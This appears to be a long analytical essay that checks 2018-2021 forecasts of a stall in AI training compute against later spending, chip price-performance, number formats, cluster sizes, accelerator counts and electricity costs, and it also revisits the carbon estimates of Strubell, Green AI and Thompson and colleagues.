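No government has led an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but private companies have together spent a larger share of GDP than either project took. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* had treated those projects as an upper bound on investment, partly because governments might never get involved. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* examined a US government project in which compute investment reached a similar share of GDP to the Manhattan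 Project or Apollo at their peaks. A congressional advisory commission had recommended a programme of that kind.

### How computing started to pay for itself

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. In its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies were buying chips for a market that had barely existed when Carey, Cotra and Pesenti made their forecasts.

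Rising revenue gave companies a reason to keep buying compute. The combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, a fifteenfold increase in two years, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Todd points out that more revenue means more money for compute. The better models that result then bring in more customers.

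This cycle works because the same chips can train models and serve customers. The hardware for GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, but the final training run cost only about $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity. A lab with no other use for the chips would have to justify the full $800 million with one model, but a company with paying customers can count a few months of chip time as the cost of the run and earn money from the chips for the rest of their useful lives.

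OpenAI had anticipated this in 2018, when it wrote that most neural-network computing already went to running finished models, so companies could reassign those chips to training or afford to buy many more. The cost forecasts written in response focused on the cost of a single training run on its own.

Companies can also rent chips to each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, which xAI had been using for its own models. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for this and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Unlike NASA, which had no comparable way to recover the cost of a Saturn V rocket, a company that builds more capacity than its own models need can recover some of the cost from a competitor. This makes building less risky.

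Companies also used AI chips for more than chatbots. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that Meta used about half of its AI chips for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. A forecast based only on the value of the largest language model would have left out this demand.

### How a lab divides its compute

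A lab uses its chips for final training runs, research and serving users. In the best public estimate of the split, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that, or 10 per cent, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

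The estimate is rough. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that the underlying reports gave separate figures of $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research compute, and that it is unclear exactly what the second covers. If the total was $4 billion, final runs took about an eighth of it.

Cotra had expected a ratio of this size, since she thought a project would cost two to ten times as much as its final run. Her assumptions imply that a project would cost $2 billion to $10 billion in 2025. OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 is within that range, but its total compute spending for 2025 is well above it. Much of the difference is probably the cost of serving users, which her estimate did not include.

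Even OpenAI's bill excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting those chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25 per cent.

A lab can change how it divides its compute, so its total spending on compute is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. OpenAI's computing capacity grew in 2025 from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million. Yet GPT-5, released that August, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released in February.

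Industry totals are an even poorer guide, because they include many chips that OpenAI and its closest rivals don't use. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI used between 10 and 15 per cent of that capacity, and OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together probably used less than half. The rest served smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as recommendation systems and image generation.

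Sixteen million H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed for three months would perform about 5e28 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP, or 1 per cent of that. OpenAI could have used about ten times Grok 4's training compute in the same three months if it had devoted all its chips to one run. The largest training run therefore need not shrink if industry spending falls a long way, or grow if spending doubles.

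### Is the spending a bubble?

If investors are paying for data centres that will never earn a return, the stall forecasts may have been early rather than wrong. There is some evidence of overspending. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that capital spending took up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that this spending had since pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow.

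OpenAI's finances are weaker. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). A full year of revenue at that rate would only just cover its compute bill for 2026, leaving nothing for staff.

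On the other hand, there was no sign of a glut of chips in the first months of 2026, when the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent. A glut should have lowered the price. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic caused much of the increase, and both rely on investors as well as customers to pay for their chips. If investors withdrew, some of that demand would disappear.

A crash in AI investment would not make every forecast right. Pesenti ruled out nine-figure training runs, but companies have already paid for several. Lohn and Musser set a deadline for a trend that had already ended, so a later crash would not affect whether they were right. The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was too low regardless of later investment.

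A crash would not necessarily stop the largest runs from growing, either. The chips already in data centres would keep working for several years, and a fall in rental prices would make a large run cheaper for any lab that still had money. In an addendum to its 2018 post, OpenAI found that past AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed, had little effect on training compute. But this precedent is weak evidence about a crash now, because until 2012 training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, which required hardly any growth in budgets. Since then, most of the growth has depended on rising spending, which a crash would cut.

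Carey's forecast would gain the most if investors refused to fund training runs of more than a few billion dollars. He would then have been right that money ends the fast growth, although his $20 billion limit for a company would have been several times too high and his date at least five years too early.

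## Which hardware assumptions failed?

If hardware had been as limited as the stall forecasters assumed, bigger budgets would have bought little extra compute. Lohn and Musser, who made the most detailed hardware assumptions of the period, expected chips to get cheaper slowly, the gains from lower numerical precision to run out, and traffic between processors to hold back the largest runs. They also estimated how many accelerators the world's data centres received each year. The assumption about traffic mattered most, because larger clusters turned out to be the biggest source of growth. Their chip count was the least accurate, but correcting it moves their conclusion by little more than a year.

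### Computing power per dollar

Lohn and Musser based their reported 5 per cent gain per dollar on rental prices on Google's cloud. Nvidia's A100 cost $2.94 an hour and performed 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Its 2017 predecessor, the V100, cost $2.48 an hour and had an advertised speed of 14 to 16.4 trillion. The A100 therefore offered 0 to 18 per cent more computation per dollar.

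The comparison was correct but had little to do with training large models, which used shorter numbers. The same report notes that GPT-3 used 16-bit arithmetic and that Nvidia's newest chip, the A100, trained models two to three times as fast as the V100 of 2017. An A100 cost 19 per cent more per hour, so after three years a dollar bought 1.7 to 2.5 times as much training. That is a doubling every two to four years, the range Lohn and Musser used in their projections, so their pessimism about recent chips did not distort their dates much.

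Performance per dollar has since improved faster than that range. On Epoch AI's bit-weighted measure, it rose by an average of 49 per cent a year (90 per cent interval 36 to 66). It rose only 6 per cent a year up to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 2023 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
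| Nvidia H100, early 2023 | 0.80 |
| Nvidia H100, late 2025 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell), late 2025 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell Ultra), late 2025 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2, late 2025 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e, late 2025 | 5.88 |

The figures for Amazon and Google are flattering because both companies design their own chips, and Epoch AI prices those chips at what Amazon and Google pay their manufacturing partners. The price Nvidia's customers pay also includes Nvidia's profit margin.

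Cost-effectiveness improves in steps because each chip generation stays on sale for several years. An analyst who looked only at 2023 and early 2024 would have found the same stagnation that Lohn and Musser found in 2021. The improvement is steadier over a longer period. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but is about 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement that also works out at 49 per cent a year.

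*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method and finds a somewhat lower rate. It tracks the fastest Nvidia data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose 69 per cent a year and launch prices rose 23 per cent a year, so speed per dollar rose about 37 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation.

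Hardware improved faster than Lohn and Musser assumed, but this hardly changes their forecast. In their most favourable case, compute per dollar doubled every two years. Using the 1.7 years that Epoch AI measured instead would delay the date when a run on the 3.4-month doubling trend cost as much as US GDP by about two months. Runs have actually grown fivefold a year, and at that pace cheaper compute accounts for about a quarter of the growth, compared with 7 to 14 per cent on the old trend under their assumptions.

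### Shorter numbers

Computers store a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its precision. Shorter formats have fewer bits for the exponent and fraction. A 32-bit format has about 4.3 billion possible bit patterns, a 16-bit format has 65,536, an 8-bit format has 256, and a 4-bit format has 16. Neural networks tolerate this lower precision surprisingly well if developers keep the most sensitive values in longer formats.

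Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. The circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more fit on a chip, and the same memory connection carries more numbers per second.

Part of the speed-up that people attribute to lower precision comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which Nvidia added to its data-centre GPUs in 2017. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. With tensor cores, it performs 495 trillion in a format closely related to 32-bit and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. Tensor cores account for a factor of seven in the total gain of about 30-fold, and shorter numbers account for a factor of four.

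| Bits per number | Support in Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Example in training |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2006 | the usual format before 16-bit hardware |
| 16 | 2016 | GPT-3, 2020 |
| 8 (floating point) | 2022 | DeepSeek's models, 2024 |
| 4 | 2024 | a 12-billion-parameter test model, 2025 |

Lohn and Musser thought that these techniques were "quickly reaching practical limitations". Developers have since halved the number of bits at least once more. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) introduces a 4-bit method and describes 8-bit training as already popular. The researchers pretrained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and reached accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. Their format builds on a technique in which small groups of numbers share a scaling factor, so 16 possible values can cover a wide range.

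It is less certain that 4-bit training works for the largest models. At six operations per parameter per token, the 12-billion-parameter model took roughly 7e23 FLOP, about twice as much as GPT-3 but only a seven-hundredth as much as Grok 4. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, October 2026) compared 4-bit methods on 8-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models, using up to a trillion tokens. It reported that many promising methods remain untested beyond small models and short runs. The paper still measured success by how small a gap remained between 4-bit and 16-bit training.

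Lohn and Musser were therefore too early rather than wrong in principle. From 4 bits, only two more halvings are possible, which would add at most a factor of four at the usual rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such gains could continue. Lohn and Musser's error made little difference to the growth in training compute. If Grok 4 used 8-bit arithmetic and GPT-3 used 16-bit, the shorter format accounted for a factor of two in the 1,600-fold increase between the two models, or 9 per cent of the growth in orders of magnitude.

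### Why a FLOP count needs its precision

On most recent chips, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic about doubles the FLOP a chip can perform in the same time. For Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 in his reply to backslashN. A run of 2.3e25 FLOP in 16-bit would therefore occupy Rubin chips for about as long as a run of 1e26 FLOP in 8-bit, so a rule that applies above 1e26 FLOP could cover the 8-bit run but not the 16-bit one.

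Nesov's forecast for Anthropic's next large model shows how much number format can matter. He used to expect an initial training run of 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit and now expects about 1.5e27 in 16-bit. The two runs would need almost the same number of chip-hours on Rubin hardware, even though the second has a quarter of the FLOP. Rubin is about 4.4 times faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit, so 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit takes as long as about 1.4e27 in 16-bit.

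Precision also affects the price-performance data, because Epoch AI uses each chip's peak figure. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips run 4-bit arithmetic about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit, rather than the usual two times, so they process about 1.5 times as many bits per second in 4-bit as in 8-bit. The GB300's advantage over the GB200 probably depends on this extra 4-bit speed, and developers who train in 8-bit would get little of that advantage.

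### Spreading one run over many chips

Lohn and Musser thought traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They noted that some experts doubted whether developers could split the training of transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, across many more processors than they were already using. Their example was Megatron-Turing, a model with 530 billion parameters that was trained on 4,480 GPUs. In 16-bit format, its parameters alone take up about a terabyte, more than ten times the memory of the largest GPU of the time.

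Its developers combined three ways of dividing the work:

- In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the arithmetic of a single layer. Megatron-Turing split each layer across the eight GPUs of one server. The GPUs have to exchange results within every layer, so this method needs the fastest connections.
- In pipeline parallelism, different servers hold different layers and pass their results along, as on an assembly line. Megatron-Turing used 35 servers in a row, so one copy of the model occupied 280 GPUs.
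- In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different text at the same time and then combine their corrections. Lohn and Musser give eight copies, but 4,480 GPUs at 280 per copy would hold 16.

Adding copies of the model is the easiest way to use more chips, because the copies need to exchange corrections only once per training step. But more copies process more text before each correction, and beyond some point the extra text improves the correction very little.

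Faster connections made it easier to use more GPUs together and to build larger processors. Nvidia's standard server in 2020 linked eight GPUs at high speed, while a Blackwell rack links 72, so developers can split a layer of a model across many more GPUs. Each Blackwell GPU also joins two pieces of silicon with a fast link, which lets Nvidia build a processor larger than a factory can print in one piece.

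However, moving data between the processor and its memory has become more of a problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed at which top GPUs exchange data with their memory rose 30 per cent a year, less than half as fast as their 16-bit computing speed. Each year a chip can do more arithmetic in the time it takes to fetch a number, so it is more likely to sit idle waiting for data.

Mixture-of-experts models reduce the demands on hardware by using only some of their parameters for each token. The 30-billion-parameter model that Agrusa and colleagues tested uses about 3 billion for each. Developers can place different experts on different chips, but tokens must then travel between the chips, which is another reason to use fast links.

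Lohn and Musser thought that developers could train larger models with less compute by using only some of a model's parameters for each token, but that the results were less capable in any one area than the largest single models. Nesov now assumes that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use this design, with eight times as many total parameters as active ones. His revised figure of 450 billion active parameters would imply about 3.6 trillion in total. Lohn and Musser had expected training to run into further technical problems above roughly one trillion.

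### From 4,480 GPUs to a million H100-equivalents

The best-documented large training run after Megatron-Turing used far more chips. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* traces the growth from a Google project that trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 to the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

AI data centres then grew much faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

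| Date | Largest site | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1.5 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 3.7 million |

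An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so Megatron-Turing's 4,480 A100s were equivalent to roughly 1,400 H100s. Colossus 2 has about a thousand times that capacity, but the number of chips has grown less. An earlier Epoch AI database listed the planned site with 550,000 GPUs, about 120 times as many as Megatron-Turing used, and the capacity of 1.4 million H100s.

These figures are for whole sites and may overstate the size of any one run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that a data centre can run many jobs at once. As a rough check, Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would have required about 160,000 H100s running for three months at 40 per cent of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 8-bit. Either number would fit inside Colossus 1, which reached 200,000 H100-equivalents five months before the model's release.

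Developers have also spread single training runs across more than one cluster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples. If the doubters had been right about transformers, neither multi-cluster training nor a run on 100,000 chips should have been practical.

The assumption about cluster size mattered a great deal. At the speed Lohn and Musser used, 163 trillion operations per second per chip, 4,480 A100s would deliver about 5.8e24 FLOP in three months. If that had remained the largest practical cluster while chips became 1.41 times faster each year, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have taken about 2e25 FLOP, which is no more than GPT-4 took and 1/25 of what Grok 4 took.

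### The count of 35 million accelerators

The estimate of 35 million accelerators a year was probably 13 to 27 times too high for 2023, and further off for 2021, when the market was smaller. According to Epoch AI's sales data, buyers spent about $39 billion on AI chips in 2023, in 2025 dollars. That would buy 1.3 million chips at roughly $30,000 each, the price of an H100 that year, or 2.6 million at half that price.

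Even with the $196 billion that buyers spent in 2025, 35 million chips would have required an average price of $5,600. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's data leave out some minor chips, but including them would not close the gap. Most of the error comes from converting revenue shares into unit shares, a step that Lohn and Musser flagged themselves.

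Their conclusion survives because demand on the trend doubled every 3.4 months. If the true supply is smaller than the estimate by some factor, the trend runs out of chips earlier by

months = 3.4 × log2(factor)

A 20-fold overestimate is 4.3 doublings, or 15 months of growth, so correcting it moves the date on which one run would need every accelerator from December 2025 to about September 2024. The largest real run was about 100 times below the trend line, and starting the trend from that run delays the date by 23 months. With both corrections, the date is August 2026, only eight months later than the original.

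Lohn and Musser's estimate of total computing power was closer to reality than their count of chips. They assumed a world stock of 105 million accelerators, which together would have sustained 1.7e22 FLOP per second. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch AI put the actual stock at just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that stock would sustain about 6e21 FLOP per second, or about a third of what they assumed. New capacity has since grown 2.5-fold a year, so actual computing power probably overtook their estimate during 2026.

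Lohn and Musser made two mistakes that largely cancelled out. They counted far too many chips, but they also assumed that factories would never make more or faster ones. As a result, their estimate of available computing power was very poor for 2021 but fairly close to what was available four years later. Supply could still be tight for a time, as the 2023 shortage showed.

### Where the growth came from

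Epoch AI split the growth in compute among the ten largest models since 2018 into more chips, longer runs and faster chips.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | about 40 per cent |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | about 33 per cent |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | about 27 per cent |

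The shares compare the logarithms of the growth rates, because the three factors multiply together. Together they give growth of 3.6-fold a year, slightly below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on some factors. Developers also seem to have used their chips slightly more efficiently each year, but Epoch AI had efficiency estimates for only 22 models and left this out of the split.

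Additional chips account for nearly half of the growth among the five largest models, and probably more than half of the growth in language models since 2020. Training runs for these language models grew 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a fifth of fivefold annual growth, although Epoch AI still describes longer runs as contributing about a third since 2018. If chips became 1.41 times faster each year, as in the longer series, the remaining 2.5-fold annual growth must have come from using more chips and using them better.

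The shares in the table fit what is known about GPT-3 and Grok 4 fairly well. Training compute grew 1,600-fold between the two models, and the shares imply that this came from about 20 times as many chips, 11 times as much training time and chips seven times as fast. The computer Microsoft built for OpenAI in 2020 had 10,000 GPUs, and Colossus 1 has 20 times as many, or 200,000. GPT-3 trained for about two weeks, so an 11-fold increase would mean around five months, which is longer than most runs.

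The forecasters mostly looked at the sources of compute growth that turned out to be smaller. Lohn and Musser examined the price and precision of chips closely, but growth depended most on clusters, and for those they relied on the doubts of unnamed experts. They did not discuss longer training runs as a source of growth.

### Will GPUs stop improving?

*Predicting GPU Performance* (Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI, 2022) forecast when faster chips would stop contributing to compute growth. It used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all the progress in GPU performance. It then projected both trends until they reached a limit.

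The first limit comes when transistors can shrink no further, which the forecast put at between 0.7 nanometres (about the width of a few atoms) and 3 nanometres. Designers could still add cores after that by giving each one fewer transistors. The second limit comes when each core has the fewest transistors it can work with. The median date was 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second, and the forecast was that progress would end between 2027 and 2035. By then, a top GPU would perform between 1e14 and 1e15 ordinary 32-bit operations per second.

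It is too early to judge the predicted dates, because they start in 2027. The lower end of the performance range already looks too low. According to Epoch AI, AMD's MI325X reached 1.6e14 in October 2024, although Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, released in 2025, reaches only 8e13.

The bigger problem is that 32-bit speed without tensor cores is a poor guide to training performance. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is slightly slower by this measure than its predecessor, the GB200, yet it performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The forecast could therefore come true while chips kept getting better for AI. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also excluded chips with stacked layers of circuits and other new designs, and they were unsure whether machine learning could be split over as many cores as their projection required.

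The cost estimate of 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP per dollar at the limit is mistaken. That is the total a single GPU would compute in three years at the forecast speed. For a $10,000 GPU, the figure would be 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP per dollar.

If chip speeds stopped improving while the other sources of growth continued at their recent rates, frontier training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. Growth would still be fast, but it would be more expensive because the price of each operation would no longer fall.

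## What became of the energy and climate arguments of 2019 to 2021?

Between 2019 and 2021, several researchers argued that the energy use and carbon emissions of training made further scaling unsustainable. This could mean that developers ought to stop, because training harms the climate too much or because expensive research shuts out people without large budgets. It could also mean that developers would have to stop, because nobody could afford to continue. Later training runs can disprove only the second claim.

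Most researchers who wrote about carbon argued that developers should change course. Neil Thompson of MIT and his colleagues predicted that rising costs would force developers to do so, and their forecast fared much like the other cost forecasts of the period.

### The five-car estimate

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions from training several language models. They ran each model for up to a day, measured the power the processors drew, and multiplied it by the training time the developers had reported. They then added 58 per cent for cooling and other overheads and applied the average emissions of US electricity. They estimated that training a Transformer with 213 million parameters once emitted 192 pounds of carbon dioxide, about a tenth of one passenger's share of a trip between New York and San Francisco.

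The number that spread was far larger: 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. It covered a neural architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used such a search to find a model called the Evolved Transformer, and had reported a total of 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every 300,000 steps took 84 hours on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, as they had for the 213-million-parameter model. Those GPUs and their server drew about 1.515 kilowatts:

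(979 million / 300,000) × 84 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kWh

At 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that gives the published figure.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. A factor of 18.7 came from the search testing its candidates on a small substitute task. The remaining factor of about five came from Google's chips and data centre, which were more efficient than the average equipment Strubell and colleagues had assumed.

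Most of the people behind this correction worked for Google, which had run the search, but figures in the 2019 paper support the correction. Strubell and colleagues included a second estimate for the search, 32,623 hours on one of Google's TPUs. Patterson and colleagues reported that Google used 200 TPUs for 6.8 days, which is about 32,640 hours. Strubell and colleagues could not convert their TPU estimate into emissions because they had no public figures for TPU power use.

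Some writers then mistook the emissions from the one-time search for those from training the model it found. That training takes 120 TPU-hours, costs about $40 and produces 2.4 kilograms of emissions, according to Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. The mistaken emissions figure was about 120,000 times higher. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, still used the five-car comparison, in a passage near Lohn and Musser's warning that a run would cost more than US GDP by 2026.

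After the correction, it was still unclear whether emissions from training mattered. Training GPT-3 alone emitted an estimated 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken figure for the search.

Strubell and colleagues did not predict a stall. They wanted researchers to report training times, governments to fund shared computers for universities, and the field to work on efficient algorithms and hardware. They also argued that renewable electricity is limited and might be better used to heat a family's home than to train a neural network, an argument that continued growth in compute does not refute.

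### Green AI

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, asked researchers to judge new models by their efficiency as well as their accuracy. They used "Red AI" for research that buys better results with massive computing power, and "Green AI" for research that produces new results without more computation, and ideally with less. They wrote the cost of a result as

cost ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training data and H is the number of experiments. Doubling any of the three doubles the cost, but performance rises only with the logarithm of the resources.

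They thought these diminishing returns were a reason to reward other kinds of research, but did not expect them to end scaling soon. They wrote that extra compute still improved results, though at a falling rate, and correctly predicted that the cost of ever larger models would not decrease soon.

Schwartz and colleagues recommended reporting the number of floating-point operations, because it doesn't depend on the hardware. Patterson and colleagues objected in 2022 that this number is a poor guide to energy use, since fetching data from main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation.

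The idea of Green AI started a field of research but did not slow frontier training runs. *Green AI* (2025), a review with the same main title as the 2019 paper, finds that researchers still widely cite the 2019 definition. The companies that train the largest models now disclose less about their compute, although Schwartz, Strubell and Patterson all recommended disclosing more.

### Why halving the error rate seemed to need 500 times the compute

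Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that developers would have to change course. They collected 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in text), and measured how much compute better results had required.

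The argument began with a theoretical minimum. In statistics, error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so dividing the error by *k* takes *k*² times as much data. Large neural networks have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow by a factor of *k*² as well. The compute needed for training is proportional to parameters times data, so it grows by a factor of *k*⁴. Halving the error should therefore take at least 16 times as much compute.

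The published results were much worse than that. On ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs, compute had grown with about the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error took about 500 (2⁹) times as much compute. The 95 per cent interval for the exponent was 7 to 13.9, and compute explained only 43 per cent of the variation in performance.

Thompson and colleagues then projected the dollar cost and emissions of further progress at the same rate, using the 2019 figures from Strubell and colleagues to convert from compute. They rounded all their numbers to powers of ten.

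| ImageNet error rate | Training compute | Cost | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 per cent (best in 2020) | 1e23 FLOP | $1 million | 450 tonnes |
| 5 per cent | 1e28 FLOP | $100 billion | 4.5 million tonnes |
| 1 per cent | 1e37 FLOP | $1e20 | 4.5e16 tonnes |

The emissions in the last row are over a million times the world's annual total. An alternative formula, in which compute grows exponentially with performance, fitted the data about equally well and gave a cost of $1e19 to reach a 5 per cent error rate.

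In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) brought the 5 per cent projection to a wider audience. They wrote that recent gains suggested an error rate of 5 per cent by 2025, but that training such a system would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

The ninth power does not produce that figure. Going from 11.5 to 5 per cent is a 2.3-fold improvement, and the projected compute depends heavily on the exponent.

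| Exponent | Basis | Extra compute for 5 per cent error | Cost, starting from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | theoretical minimum | 28-fold | $28 million |
| 9 | operations in one pass through the network | 1,800-fold | $1.8 billion |
| about 14 | hardware used × training time | 116,000-fold | about $100 billion |

The 100,000-fold increase in the projection matches the exponent of about 14 that Thompson and colleagues found when they estimated compute from the hardware each paper reported, a measure they considered less precise. The essay explains the ninth power and then gives the $100 billion cost, so a reader would naturally assume that the cost was calculated from the ninth power. The ninth power actually gives a cost not far above $1.5 billion, the highest estimate for Grok 4 at cloud prices.

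### Does "along current lines" save the forecast?

Thompson and colleagues wrote that progress "along current lines" was becoming unsustainable. They did not expect anyone to reach the targets in their table, and predicted that researchers would either find more efficient methods or give up on those problems.

Image classification improved without a training run costing anywhere near $100 billion. A later revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* lists CoCa, a Google model from 2022, as the best on ImageNet, with an error rate of 9 per cent. That was slightly behind a steady path from 11.5 per cent in 2020 to 5 per cent in 2025, which would have reached about 8 per cent in 2022.

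Companies did pay for thousands of times more compute, but they used it to train language models. Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as much compute as the best image classifier of 2020, and a twentieth of what Thompson and colleagues had projected for a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet. Even with their steepest exponent, 5,000 times more compute would have cut the error rate to about 6 per cent. No training run came near the $100 billion that the essay projected.

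The arithmetic holds for progress "along current lines". If the compute required rises with the ninth or fourteenth power of performance, large improvements soon become unaffordable, as does doubling compute every 3.4 months. But Thompson and colleagues also forecast that computational limits would "soon be constraining", and the condition does not excuse that forecast. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 1,600-fold in the five years after GPT-3, while AI systems became able to do a wider range of things.

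The arguments presented two options, more efficient methods or much slower progress, and left out the possibility that companies would spend far more. The 2021 essay cited GPT-3's $4 million cost as an early sign of the problem, because OpenAI had found a mistake in its work and decided that retraining would cost too much. OpenAI later spent $100 million on GPT-4.

More efficient methods also arrived, as Thompson and colleagues had hoped. Their analysis implied that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.2-fold a year, and later estimates for language models are closer to threefold a year. If a defender of the forecast counted these gains as a change in the lines of progress, any continued progress would also count as one, and no outcome could have proved the forecast wrong.

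### How much of the cost was electricity?

Electricity was too small a part of the bill for energy to limit training before money or chips did. GPT-3 shows this clearly, because OpenAI gave Patterson and colleagues measurements for the run. It used 10,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for 14.8 days. Each drew 330 watts, including its share of the server, and the data centre used another 10 per cent for cooling and other overheads:

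10,000 GPUs × 355 hours × 0.330 kW × 1.10 ≈ 1.29 million kWh

At $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, the average US price that Strubell and colleagues used, the electricity for the run cost about $154,000. That is 3 per cent of the $4.6 million that Lohn and Musser thought closest to the run's true cost, and 9 per cent of their minimum estimate of $1.65 million.

Strubell and colleagues had found similar shares in 2019. The electricity for all 4,789 training jobs behind one of their own language models cost $9,870. Renting the same computing time in the cloud would have cost $103,000 to $350,000, so electricity was 3 to 10 per cent of the rental price. In their later cost study, Cottier and colleagues found that electricity added about a tenth to the hardware cost of frontier runs.

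If the price of electricity had doubled, training GPT-3 would have cost at most 9 per cent more. A carbon tax of $100 a tonne would have added $55,000, or about 1 per cent. The training run drew less than 4 megawatts and used about 0.012 per cent of Microsoft's electricity for the year, so supply was not a problem either. Power became a serious constraint only when single sites began to need hundreds of megawatts.

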